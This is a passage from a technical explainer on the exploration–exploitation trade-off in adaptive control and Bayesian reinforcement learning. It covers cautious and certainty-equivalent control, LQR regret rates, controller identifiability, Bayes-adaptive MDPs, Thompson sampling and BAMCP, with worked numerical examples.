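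Suppose the true baseline and slope are both 10. A firm that settles at x = 8 may believe the slope is 8 and the baseline is 26. It predicts sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90, and actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. Another firm may settle at x = 12, believing the slope is 12 and the baseline is −14, and it correctly predicts sales of 130. Both earn 58 after costs, while x = 10 would earn 60. Both therefore underestimate the best attainable payoff, as closed-loop identification implies, even though the second firm overestimates the effect of advertising. Luck alone can lead two firms with identical models and initial beliefs to these different positions.

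The damage may be small, though. The firm's belief keeps some variance, so the firm is not falsely certain, and its expected loss from not knowing the slope is 1/(2V) per round. Moving the action by D from the best guess loses D²/2 and adds about D² to V. At V = 1, doubling the precision loses 0.5 and saves 0.25 in every later round, so the firm recovers the loss in two rounds. At V = 100, doubling the precision loses 50 and saves 0.0025 per round, so recovery would take 20,000 rounds.

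A firm that cares less about later payoffs than about present ones may therefore be right to stop learning. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that under similar regularity conditions, even the optimal forward-looking policy leaves the slope unlearned whenever the agent discounts the future at all. So a wrong final estimate does not prove that the rule is bad. Certainty equivalence is flawed because it can stop learning even when the firm could still gain useful information by giving up only a little present payoff.

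In some systems the loss is large. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares controllers in a linear system where the action affects how informative the measurements are. The baseline is an *open-loop* policy, which fixes every action in advance without using the measurements. When the measurements are moderately informative, a policy that probes occasionally can beat this baseline by an amount proportional to the running time. Certainty equivalence beats it only by a constant, so over a long run it gets almost no benefit from the measurements.

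### How caution turns an agent off

Taking uncertainty into account does not by itself solve the problem. In another example by Kaji and colleagues, a central bank tries to hold inflation at a target without knowing how strongly its policy works. Inflation is harder to predict when the bank acts very differently from before, so the cautious rule moves the bank towards its average past action, where it learns nothing about the strength of its policy's effect.

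With a known baseline of zero, caution pulls the action towards zero instead. Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) gave an early account of what this can lead to. In the earlier model, y = bu + noise, the cautious action is u = mw/(m² + p), where w is the target, m is the estimate of the gain b, and p is the variance of that estimate. Suppose the gain also takes a small random step each round. The estimator allows for this drift by adding a fixed amount q to p each round (Rathouský, 2014, *Active Adaptive Control*). If the noise variance is s, one round goes as follows.

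1. The variance p determines the cautious action u, and a larger variance means a smaller action.
2. The agent observes the result, which reduces the variance to p/(1 + pu²/s). A small action leaves it almost unchanged.
3. The gain drifts, and the variance rises by q.
4. If it is now higher than at the start of the round, the next action will be smaller and will teach the agent even less.

The table below shows this loop with w = s = 1 and a starting variance of 0.04. For simplicity, the estimated gain stays at 0.2. Drift, where present, adds 0.09 per round.

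| Round | Action, constant gain | Action, drifting gain | Variance, drifting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3.51 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

With a constant gain, each result makes the agent a little more confident, and its action rises towards the certainty-equivalent value of 5. If the gain drifts, the action falls almost to zero, and by round 10 the expected output is 0.06 against a target of 1.

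The variance formula shows why the agent can't recover by waiting. A measurement reduces the variance by p²u²/(s + pu²), which is always less than (pu)²/s. Under the cautious rule, pu is smaller in magnitude than mw, so the agent can never remove more than m²w²/s per round, however uncertain it is. Here that limit is 0.04, and drift adds more than twice as much. This fits Ritschel's observation that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small. A gain that changes sign is especially dangerous because the estimate has to pass near zero. Noise also moves the estimate, and a chance jump can restart the controller, but the designer can't count on one.

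For these reasons, Ritschel recommends the cautious controller for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and considers it generally unsuitable for systems that vary over time. A coding agent could have a similar problem in a repository that other people keep changing. As its knowledge becomes outdated, it might make only trivial edits. These would reveal little about how the code now behaves, and the agent would have more reason to be careful as other people's changes accumulated.

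Designers seldom know how fast a parameter drifts. If they assume it is constant, Rathouský points out, the variance can only fall, and new data eventually hardly affect the estimate, so the controller misses real changes. The usual solution is *forgetting*, a family of methods that artificially keep the variance from getting too low. A common version divides the variance at each step by a number slightly below 1. With 0.95, the variance of an idle controller doubles in about 14 steps. Forgetting can therefore turn off a cautious controller even if the system is not drifting.

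A certainty-equivalent controller does not shrink its actions in this way, but a lack of varied data can harm it too. During a quiet period, many combinations of parameters may fit the data equally well, and noise can move the estimates a long way without any visible effect. Eventually the estimates may reach values that make the controller unstable. The output then swings widely, which the controller was supposed to prevent, but the swings supply the informative data it needs to correct its estimates, and the system becomes quiet again. Engineers call these episodes *bursting*, and Anderson analysed them in 1985.

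### What the repairs cost

Because cautious control is relatively easy to design, as Flídr and Šimandl note, engineers often repair it instead of replacing it. Ritschel's lecture gives formulas for several of these repairs.

The simplest is a *minimum action*. If the cautious action u_c is at least as large as a chosen limit u_min, the controller uses it. Otherwise, it applies u_min in the same direction:

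u = u_min × sign(u_c) when |u_c| < u_min.

Each measurement then leaves a variance below s/u_min², however uncertain the agent was before. In the drifting example, a minimum action of 1 holds the variance at about 0.35. The expected squared error before noise is then 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the cautious action at that variance, so the minimum adds about 0.09 to the error per round. Ritschel notes that the limit adds a disturbance when turn-off happens but does not prevent it. When the estimate is near zero, noise can also flip the sign of u_c, making the action jump between −1 and 1.

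A second repair puts a *bound on the variance*. While the variance is no larger than the square of the estimated gain, the next variance must stay below a fraction γ of that square. If the variance is already larger, the controller must cut it to a fraction α of its present value. In the one-gain model without drift, the latter requirement means

u² ≥ (s/p)(1/α − 1),

so halving the variance takes an action of at least √(s/p). Unlike a fixed minimum, this demand depends on how much the agent knows and how noisy its measurements are. But the bound applies whether or not the agent has any use for the information. In the first round of the table, with γ = 0.5, it would raise the action from 2.5 to 5 and double the expected squared error, from 0.5 to 1.

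The designer can instead add a *reward for information* to the loss. The version with the parameter r breaks down when the estimated gain is zero, but Ritschel lists others, one of which adds ρ times the variance that remains after the measurement. With an estimated gain of zero, minimising this loss gives

u² = (s/p)(√(ρp/s) − 1) if ρp > s, and u = 0 otherwise.

The controller stays idle until its uncertainty is large enough to justify a test. It then has two equally good actions, one positive and one negative. In more complicated systems, this method requires a numerical search or an approximation of the loss, and ρ is difficult to choose. Another version rewards large prediction errors. In a system where some actions only make the output noisier, the controller could earn that reward without learning anything.

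The fourth repair adds a *test signal* u_x to the control u_c, so that u = u_c + u_x. A common choice for u_x is a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches between +d and −d in an irregular pattern. The signal does not depend on the agent's belief, so growing uncertainty can't shrink it. It raises the expected squared error by (m² + p)d² per round. The m²d² part remains for as long as the signal lasts, even after the controller has learned the gain almost exactly. With m = 1 and d = 0.1, that part is 0.01 per round. The designer can let the signal fade if the gain is constant, but some signal has to continue if the gain drifts.

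Rathouský's own algorithms choose the disturbance more selectively. They first compute an ordinary control plan, then search a limited region around it for the change that would provide the most information over the next several steps. The limit caps the harm to performance. The goal is *persistent excitation*, which in matrix form reads

P⁻¹(t + M) − P⁻¹(t) ≥ γI.

Here P is the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates, its inverse measures information, I is the identity matrix, and γ is now the minimum information that every combination of parameters must gain over each stretch of M steps. A weaker rule, such as a lower limit on the total information, would let the controller learn a lot about one parameter and nothing about another. The search is difficult because the problem can have several local optima and the computation grows with the size of the system. The forecast of what the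 controller will learn also treats the current estimates as correct. Rathouský starts from a certainty-equivalent plan because his analysis found serious convergence and stability problems in cautious control over long horizons.

A controller that plans for its own learning needs these additions less. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) shows one simulated run of a dual controller on an integrator, a system in which each action adds to a running total. The gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. The controller began probing well before the sign change, alternated between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero, and had little difficulty controlling the process. The example included no other controller for comparison. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) compared controllers on an integrator with a time-varying gain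 and found that an approximate dual controller performed much better than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controllers.

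## When does acting on the best estimate teach the agent enough?

Despite the failures described earlier, certainty equivalence is exactly optimal in one large class of problems. In many others, an agent that follows it learns enough with little or no deliberate probing. Which case applies depends on what the agent would observe while acting on its estimate.

### Where certainty equivalence is exact

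The standard setting for this question is *linear-quadratic control*. Suppose a drone is trying to hover and is a distance x from its target. Its next distance is ax + bu + noise, where u is its thrust, a is the share of the distance that persists, and b is the effect of one unit of thrust. The penalty at each step is x² + ru², where x² penalizes distance from the target and ru² penalizes effort, with weight r. The best rule multiplies the distance by a fixed number, u = Kx, and K is called the *feedback*. With several state variables and inputs, a, b and K become matrices, and engineers write the first two as A and B.

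First suppose the drone knows a and b but sees its position only through a noisy sensor. Its belief about x has mean m and variance v. The future cost of arriving at a state x′ is Px′² plus a constant, where P follows from a, b and r. If the noise in the motion has variance s, the expected cost of thrust u, leaving out constants, is

ru² + P(am + bu)² + P(a²v + s).

The last term does not contain u, so the best thrust is the same as if v were zero. Moving doesn't change v either, because the sensor is equally noisy everywhere. The drone therefore has no reason for caution or probing, and treating m as the true position is exactly optimal.

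If b is unknown, the drone again has reasons for caution and probing. The harm from a mistake about b grows with the thrust, and past thrusts determine how well the drone can estimate b.

### What a fixed feedback hides

Now suppose the drone sees its position exactly but does not know a or b. If it always uses u = Kx, its next position is

ax + bKx + noise = (a + bK)x + noise.

The agent can learn only the sum a + bK from its data, however long it flies. Infinitely many pairs (a, b) give that same sum, and the best feedback usually differs between them.

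Let a = b = r = 1 and let the noise have variance 1. The best feedback is about K = −0.618, with an average cost of 1.618 per step. A drone that estimates a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 calculates that K = −0.5 is best. It predicts that a share 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 of its error will persist, which matches the true share, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because its predictions are right, it has no reason to revise its estimates, so learning is again incomplete, even though the system never stops moving. Its average cost is 1.667 per step. The loss is only 3%, but it continues indefinitely and adds up to about 490 over 10,000 steps.

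*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows how the same ignorance can be harmless. If effort isn't penalized (r = 0), the best feedback cancels the predicted error completely, so K = −a/b, which is −1 here. Under that feedback, the models that fit the data are those with a = b, and −1 is the best feedback for all of them except a = b = 0. The drone can't tell whether its engine is weak or strong, but it can still choose the best feedback. When effort is penalized, the drone has to decide how much of the error to cancel, and for that it needs to know b itself.

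### The price of adding noise

The obvious remedy is to vary the thrust slightly at random, so that u is no longer an exact multiple of x. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis proved in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) that the regret of slightly randomised versions of certainty equivalence grows nearly as the square root of the number of steps T. Simchowitz and Foster then proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) that no method can achieve a better rate when the agent knows nothing about the structure of A and B.

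A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Random noise of variance n adds about n to the loss at each step, or nT over T steps. After those T steps, the squared error in the hidden part of the model is about 1/(nT). Near the optimum, the loss per step is proportional to this squared error, so over a further T steps the error adds about 1/n. The total, nT + 1/n, is smallest at n = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For T = 10,000, the best variance is 0.01, and the noise and the remaining error each add about 100 to the loss.

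The algorithm that Simchowitz and Foster analyse works much like this. It starts from a feedback that already keeps the system stable and divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period it re-estimates A and B, computes the feedback that would be best if the estimates were exact, and adds random noise that shrinks with each period. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows as √(d_u²d_xT), where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables, so regret doubles with twice as many inputs or four times as many state variables.

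More sophisticated exploration can't improve this rate because, as *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) explains, a controller that approaches the optimum must generate nearly the same data as the optimal controller, and those data may not distinguish systems that need different feedback. Before 2020, some researchers conjectured that logarithmic regret was achievable because the objective function curves steeply around the best feedback. Simchowitz and Foster showed that the conjecture is false in general.

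Their result is weak evidence about random exploration outside linear systems. In a linear system, a small change in the action shifts the next state in proportion, so an agent that adds noise in every direction eventually learns how the whole system responds. In problems with discrete states, they point out, the same kind of exploration can take exponentially longer as the task gets longer, because random steps rarely form a long useful sequence. A coding agent is probably closer to the discrete case, since a randomly altered command usually just produces an error message.

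### When the hidden part does not matter

Many agents do know something about the structure of their environment. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, asks when such knowledge removes the need for added noise. In Liu's models, A and B are known functions of an unknown list of parameters, and each entry of the matrices changes linearly with those parameters. A change in the parameters is *invisible* if it leaves A + BK the same while the agent uses the best feedback K. *Controller identifiability* holds if no invisible change alters the best feedback. In symbols, with Δ for a small change,

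if ΔA + ΔB·K = 0, then ΔK = 0.

The definition concerns only first-order changes in K, but Liu proves that in these models it holds if and only if all sufficiently close systems that look the same under the best feedback have exactly the same best feedback.

One of Liu's examples has two separate channels. In the first, the agent knows the effect of its input but not how strongly the state persists, which it soon learns through ordinary control. In the second, the present state has no influence on the next one, so any input only adds to the penalty the agent is trying to minimize. The agent does not know how strongly the input in this channel acts and will never find out, because the best input is zero regardless of its effect. The coding agent that gave up on the indexing tool also left something unmeasured, but the answer would have changed which tool it should use.

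Liu's theorem gives the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over T steps when the true system lies in a small neighbourhood of a known starting model.

- If the best feedback does not respond to the unknown parameters, to first order, the regret stays bounded.
- If it does respond and controller identifiability holds at the starting model, the regret grows as log T.
- If controller identifiability fails there, the regret grows as √T.

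The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state exactly, that some feedback stabilises the starting model, and that any persistent error eventually raises the cost. The noise must be independent from step to step, with mean zero and a finite variance that is positive in every direction. The lower bounds also need a sufficiently smooth noise distribution. The most restrictive assumption is the size of the neighbourhood, whose radius is proportional to T^(−1/4). If the constant of proportionality is 1, the radius is 0.32 for T = 100 steps and 0.1 for T = 10,000.

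The table omits constants and uses natural logarithms. It includes log² T, a slightly slower rate that several algorithms achieve, and a constant loss of 1 per step, which an agent stuck on a wrong estimate might suffer.

| Growth of regret | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | Average loss per step over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| log² T | 21 | 85 | 0.0085 |
| √T | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
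| T | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

Controller identifiability therefore makes a difference of about a factor of two over 100 steps and about a factor of eleven over 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, log² T drops below √T only after about 5,500 steps. For an agent with a short task, whether it gets stuck may matter far more than which of the two better rates it achieves.

The logarithm comes from an algorithm that adds no exploratory noise. It keeps its feedback fixed for a period, then re-estimates only the visible part of the parameters and doubles the length of the next period. After N steps the squared error is about 1/N, and each of the next 2N steps adds about that much loss, for a total of about 2. Every period therefore adds roughly the same loss, so the total grows with the number of doublings, which is only about 13 in 10,000 steps.

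In the third case, the agent could achieve the √T rate without learning. Its starting feedback is wrong by about T^(−1/4), so it loses about the square of that, 1/√T, per step, which adds up to about √T over T steps. If an agent already has a model this good and its remaining errors are invisible and harmful, probing can't improve the rate, although it might reduce the constant.

### How much prior knowledge is enough?

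In the drone example, knowing b is enough, because subtracting bK from the observed sum leaves a. Knowing a is also enough if K isn't zero. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) proves regret of order log² T for the matrix versions of both cases. It also shows that regret of order √T is unavoidable when the agent knows A but the best feedback is degenerate, the matrix counterpart of K = 0.

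Controller identifiability often requires full knowledge of the system. Liu proves that if A is invertible and the cost function penalizes every input, the condition holds only when ordinary optimal control reveals every unknown feature of A and B. Vignola and colleagues extend the theory to problems in which some or all inputs are unpenalized, where the agent can do well without learning the whole system. With m inputs, each independent unpenalized input can add up to m directions of parameter error that the agent cannot detect but that do no harm.

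Their algorithm starts with a feedback that the designer knows to be stable, and adds noise during a warm-up period whose length is proportional to log T. After that it uses certainty equivalence with no added noise. If an estimate yields no acceptable feedback, or the state becomes too large, the algorithm returns permanently to the original feedback. A bad estimate could therefore spoil the whole run, so the warm-up has to be long enough to make that very unlikely. Wherever controller identifiability holds, the expected regret is at most a constant times log² T. Unlike Liu's method, the algorithm does not need a nearly correct initial model, but it needs to know the number of steps and rough bounds on the system in advance.

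A simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with no penalty for using force, illustrates this. Pushing the cart changes its speed and the pole's rotation in a proportion that depends only on the pole's length. One learner knew this proportion and had to estimate only the strength of the push, while another estimated the two effects separately. Over 700,000 steps, averaged across 100 runs, the first learner's regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound, so measuring the pole beforehand was enough to make continued exploration unnecessary. The second learner's regret grew visibly faster.

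Learning can be slow even when the objective does not penalize effort. In another example, an unknown number θ between −0.05 and 0.05 determines how an input affects part of the state. At θ = 0 the best action is to do nothing, which reveals nothing about θ, so controller identifiability fails. It holds at every other value, but near zero the best inputs are tiny and the data barely distinguish a small positive θ from a small negative one, even though the two call for opposite actions. The worst-case regret therefore grows as √T even if a designer rules out θ = 0, so controller identifiability can hold and still be of little practical help. The proven lower bound also has very small constants and does not rise above zero until about 44 million steps.

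Similar results exist beyond this simple setting. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) cites square-root lower bounds for a class of partially observed linear systems. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that in smooth nonlinear systems, regret can grow as a power of log T if data from the optimal policy would identify all the unknown parameters. The agent first needs an exploratory policy that brings its estimate close to the true parameters.

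### Smooth rules that never finish learning

These results may seem to conflict with the theorem by Kaji and colleagues on the advertising firm, which almost surely ends with a wrong estimate even though its model has the right form. The theorem covers smooth rules that respond to errors the current data cannot detect. To state the second condition exactly, let h(α, β) be the action a rule would choose if it knew the baseline α and the slope β. At the true parameters, the rule must satisfy

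h_β ≠ h × h_α,

where the subscripts mean the rate of change of h with respect to β or α. An undetectable revision raises the slope estimate by a small amount d and lowers the baseline estimate by hd, so it changes the action by about (h_β − h × h_α)d.

This is almost exactly the failure of controller identifiability. The firm that maximises profit sets its advertising equal to the slope, so h = β, h_β = 1 and h_α = 0, and the condition holds. Suppose instead that the firm wants sales of exactly 90. If the true baseline and slope are both 10, it should choose x = 8, and it will still choose x = 8 if it wrongly believes they are 26 and 8. The error that cost the first firm money is harmless here, just as the drone with free thrust could ignore the strength of its engine. The theorem therefore does not apply to rules that aim at a target in this way.

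Where the condition does hold, the failure does not depend on caution. In their inflation example, a central bank that uses certainty equivalence fails as a cautious bank does. They also simulated 2,000 advertisers who shared the same prior belief, centred on the truth. After 5,000 rounds, the advertisers' estimates had practically stopped moving. Of the advertisers, 56% attributed too much of their sales to the baseline and 44% too little.

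The theorem is consistent with the control results because the agents' actions vary for different reasons. The firm's action varies only while its belief does, and that variation dies out. Simchowitz and Foster's controller adds noise that does not depend on the belief. If the noise at step t has variance 1/√t, the variances add up to about 200 over 10,000 steps, and the sum grows without limit. In a linear system, random disturbances also keep moving the state, so the action Kx varies even when K is fixed. That is enough to reveal a + bK, which is all the agent needs if it has the right prior knowledge. The firm has no outside source of variation, and Kaji and colleagues note that having one could change their conclusion.

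The two theories also use different measures of success. Regret counts a loss at step 10,000 as heavily as a loss at step 1. Kaji and colleagues prove that any policy whose regret grows more slowly than T achieves the best possible long-run average, so regret that grows as log T or √T is good enough by that standard. But discounting, which gives later losses less weight, can make it right to stop learning, so an agent that explores at the best possible rate may still explore more than its owner would want.

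Their simulations of forward-looking firms show how little an agent that discounts the future may learn. The true slope was 1, and each firm valued the next period at 60% of the present one. One group of firms started with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they considered the true slope quite plausible. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was 0.53 in this group and 1.36 in another group that started at 1.5 with the same standard deviation.

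### A test for designers

To check whether an agent's normal behaviour would reveal any error that matters, a designer can look for other models that predict the same results from that behaviour as the agent's current model does. If the same action is best under all the models, certainty equivalence is enough. If a different action is best under some of them, the agent needs variation from noise or a scheduled experiment, or a fact that a person can supply.

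The search has to include models that predict almost the same results, since θ = 0.01 was nearly as hard to detect as θ = 0. The search can cover only the errors the designer thinks of. Vignola and colleagues note that designers generally can't verify controller identifiability before learning, because it depends on the true system. The regret rates also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which it can't always do in environments with traps.

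A coding agent might run only the fast tests before each commit. If it is wrong about how long those tests take, it will soon notice. If it is wrong about the order in which the test runner runs them, it may never notice, but as long as the tests are independent, knowing the true order wouldn't change what it does. If it wrongly believes that the slow tests still pass, every commit will look fine and the agent will keep building on broken code. Running the slow tests once a night would reveal the mistake by morning.

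## What would the best possible trade-off be?

A nightly run of the slow tests would catch the coding agent's mistake, but once a night may be too often or not often enough. In principle, the agent could calculate the right schedule. It would have to treat its belief as part of its situation and plan how each action would change both that belief and the environment.

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In each state s the agent chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. An agent that does not know these probabilities has a belief b over possible environments, and each observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

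new b(e) ∝ old b(e) × P(s′ | s, a, e).

Here e is one possible environment, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Environments gain probability if they made the observation likely, and lose it otherwise.

A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* adds the belief to the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, add the history instead, which comes to the same thing because the initial belief and the history together determine the current belief. The value V(s, b) of being in state s with belief b then satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation through the values of those that may follow it:

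V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ].

The sum is over the possible next states s′. P̄ is the transition probability averaged over the belief b, b′ is the belief after the agent sees s′, and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the agent doesn't know the rewards either, R becomes the average reward under b, and the agent also uses each reward it receives to update its belief.

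The agent does not know the environment, but it knows how this larger problem works because it can calculate how likely each observation is and how that observation would change its belief. A policy that solves the equation is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's initial belief.

### Dual control in another notation

Feldbaum's problem has the same structure. For the guest in the shower, Wang and colleagues take as the state the estimated gain m and its variance p, and write

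J(m, p) = min over u of [ expected loss now + expected J(m′, p′) ],

where m′ and p′ are the estimate and variance after the next measurement. Control engineers minimise a cost where reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward, but both equations plan through the change in belief. According to Klenske and Hennig, Feldbaum coined "dual control" for the idea that machine learning researchers now also call Bayesian reinforcement learning. There is a small difference in bookkeeping. Feldbaum added the unknown parameters themselves to the state, as quantities the controller can't see, while a Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the belief about them.

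Neither equation has a separate term that rewards information. An informative action scores well because the agent will, on average, choose better afterwards, which raises V(s′, b′). *Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) concludes that exploration and exploitation are the same thing for a Bayes-optimal agent. The designer therefore doesn't have to set a value for information, such as the r and ρ of the earlier repairs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach "deliberate exploration" and distinguishes it from methods that add a bonus or randomise actions.

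### A safe option and an untried one

Suppose the coding agent's text search still gives a reward of 0.5 per task. A new indexing tool gives a reward of 1 on every task if it supports the repository's language, and 0 on every task if it does not. The agent believes the tool works with probability q, and has N tasks left. The agent can learn whether this tool works from a single try, unlike the earlier tool, which worked some of the time.

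If the agent tries the tool first, it earns N when the tool works. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first task and goes back to text search for the rest. Its expected total is

qN + (1 − q) × 0.5(N − 1).

Never trying the tool earns 0.5N. Trying is better exactly when

q > 1/(N + 1).

With one task left, the agent should try the tool only if it has at least a 50% chance of working, but with nine left, a 10% chance is enough. A rule that considers only the present task would require 50% in both cases.

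With q = 0.2 and N = 9, trying the tool earns an expected 0.2 on the first task, which is 0.3 less than text search. But the other eight tasks are then worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8, compared with 4 if the agent learns nothing. The 0.8 gained on later tasks exceeds the 0.3 lost on the first, so trying raises the expected total from 4.5 to 5.0. Waiting only reduces the number of tasks that can benefit, so if the agent should try the tool at all, it should do so on the first task. This assumes that a failed try loses only the reward of one task. A try that could do permanent damage needs a different calculation.

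The same reasoning applies if the tasks never end and the agent discounts by γ. The threshold is then (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), the same as for an agent with 1/(1 − γ) tasks left. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to 20 tasks and a threshold of about 4.8%.

When results are noisy, one try is no longer enough to show how good an option is, but some problems of this kind still have an exact solution. The *Gittins index* of an option is the guaranteed reward per round that the agent would consider just as good as being free to try the option for as long as it likes. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019) recount in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* that an agent facing several independent options can compute each index separately and always take the option with the highest index. Guez and colleagues use the index for a choice between a guaranteed 0.5 and an option that gives a reward of 1 with an unknown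 probability, with γ = 0.95. Suppose the agent initially considered all probabilities equally likely and has since seen 16 successes and 18 failures. Its estimate of the probability is 17/36, or about 0.47, but the option's index is 0.5044. Because the index is above 0.5, the agent should try the option again, though the advantage is tiny.

### Sampling a world instead of planning for all of them

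*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, takes much less computation. The agent draws one possible environment from its belief, takes the action that would be best in that environment, and updates its belief. With the indexing tool, the agent tries the tool with probability q on each task until it has tried it once, however many tasks remain. For q = 0.2, the expected totals are as follows.

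| Tasks | Never try | Posterior sampling | Bayes-optimal | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.71 | 5.00 | 5.40 |
| 99 | 49.50 | 58.60 | 59.00 | 59.40 |

Over one or three tasks, posterior sampling does worse than never trying, because it gives up reward to gain information that it has no time to use. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) gives a single remaining period as an extreme case, and explains that posterior sampling makes no explicit trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Over nine tasks, posterior sampling instead often delays a test that it should make at once.

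Over 99 tasks the difference hardly matters. The regret of posterior sampling in this example never exceeds 1 − q, or 0.8, however long the series, so the average loss per task shrinks towards zero. This makes posterior sampling attractive for long problems, especially as it only has to solve one environment at a time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that it may do poorly when time matters and a fairly good option is already known.

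Sampling can fail more seriously when information takes several steps to reach. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a corridor with a reward at one end, where the agent starts in the middle and considers both ends equally likely to hold the reward. It learns nothing until it reaches an end. If each end is ten steps away, a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end in ten steps. An agent that draws a new sample at every step changes direction at random and needs 100 steps on average. Keeping one sample for a whole episode prevents this. But if the agent starts one step from the left end, it should look there first, and an agent that keeps one sample still heads for the far end half the time. In a long corridor with discounting, it gets only about half the Bayes-optimal value.

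### Why exact solutions are rare

The belief about the indexing tool could take only three values: the initial q, 0 and 1. In most problems, the belief is a distribution over a continuous range of environments and almost never returns to an earlier value. A planner then has to consider every history that might occur. With five actions and three possible results of each, there are 15 histories after one step and about 3 × 10²³ after 20. For rich models, even P̄ is hard to compute, because averaging over all possible environments requires an integral with no exact formula.

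How bad this gets depends partly on how long the agent stays uncertain. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) defines a complexity measure based on how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather enough information to remove all uncertainty. For the indexing tool, one try is enough. The paper's exact planner uses this measure to plan more efficiently but is still intractable, so the paper also proposes an approximate planner that groups similar beliefs.

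### Planning with sampled environments

*Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning* (BAMCP), introduced by Guez and colleagues in 2012, approximates the Bayes-optimal action by simulating possible futures. Before each real action, the planner builds a tree whose branches are sequences of future actions and observations, repeating four steps until time runs out.

1. It draws one environment from the current belief.
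2. Starting from the present, it simulates that environment. At each point already in the tree, it takes the action with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for actions it has rarely simulated.
3. When the simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds one new point and continues with a simple default policy to estimate the remaining reward.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average value of every action along the path.

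The agent then takes the action with the highest average, observes the real result, updates its belief and starts again. The exploration bonus in step 2 only affects how the planner allocates its simulations, and doesn't make information more attractive in the real environment.

The planner saves a great deal of computation by never updating the belief inside the tree. To see why this works, suppose that 1,000 simulations begin by trying the indexing tool, with q = 0.2 and nine tasks left. In about 200 of them, the sampled environment is one where the tool works, and only these reach the branch where the first try gives a reward of 1. So the tool works in every environment on that branch, just as if the planner had applied Bayes' rule there. The total reward approaches 9 on that branch and 4 on the other, so the average for trying the tool approaches 5.0. If the planner instead solved each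 sampled environment separately and averaged the results, it would get 5.4, the average reward of an agent that already knew whether the tool works.

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal value, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. Near ties between actions take the longest to resolve, as in the earlier case with an index of 0.5044. The planner also saves time by generating only the parts of a sampled environment that the simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in one maze.

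That maze has 264 states and three flags. On reaching the goal, the agent earns one point for every flag it has collected since its last visit. With up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP earned an average of 965 points over 20,000 steps. A method that combines several sampled environments optimistically earned 671, and one that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions earned 185. Asmuth and Littman's tree search earned 241. This search keeps an upper bound on the value of each action. When all rewards are far away, the bounds stay too high until the search has covered every path to that depth. BAMCP's researchers tuned the three competitors to each task but did not tune BAMCP's search constant. BAMCP's advantage was much smaller in a simple nine-state problem, where it scored 387.6 and the bonus method scored 386.

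Their 2014 experiments show more directly when planning for information helps. In one, the agent meets a series of mushrooms from a real dataset, each described by 22 attributes, and may eat or ignore each one. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring it. Since 51.8% are edible, eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom on average. BAMCP achieved a positive discounted return over 150 steps, even with no initial examples and a statistical model of mushrooms that was only a rough guess. Posterior sampling with the same model did worse, even when both agents received 15 labelled examples in advance.

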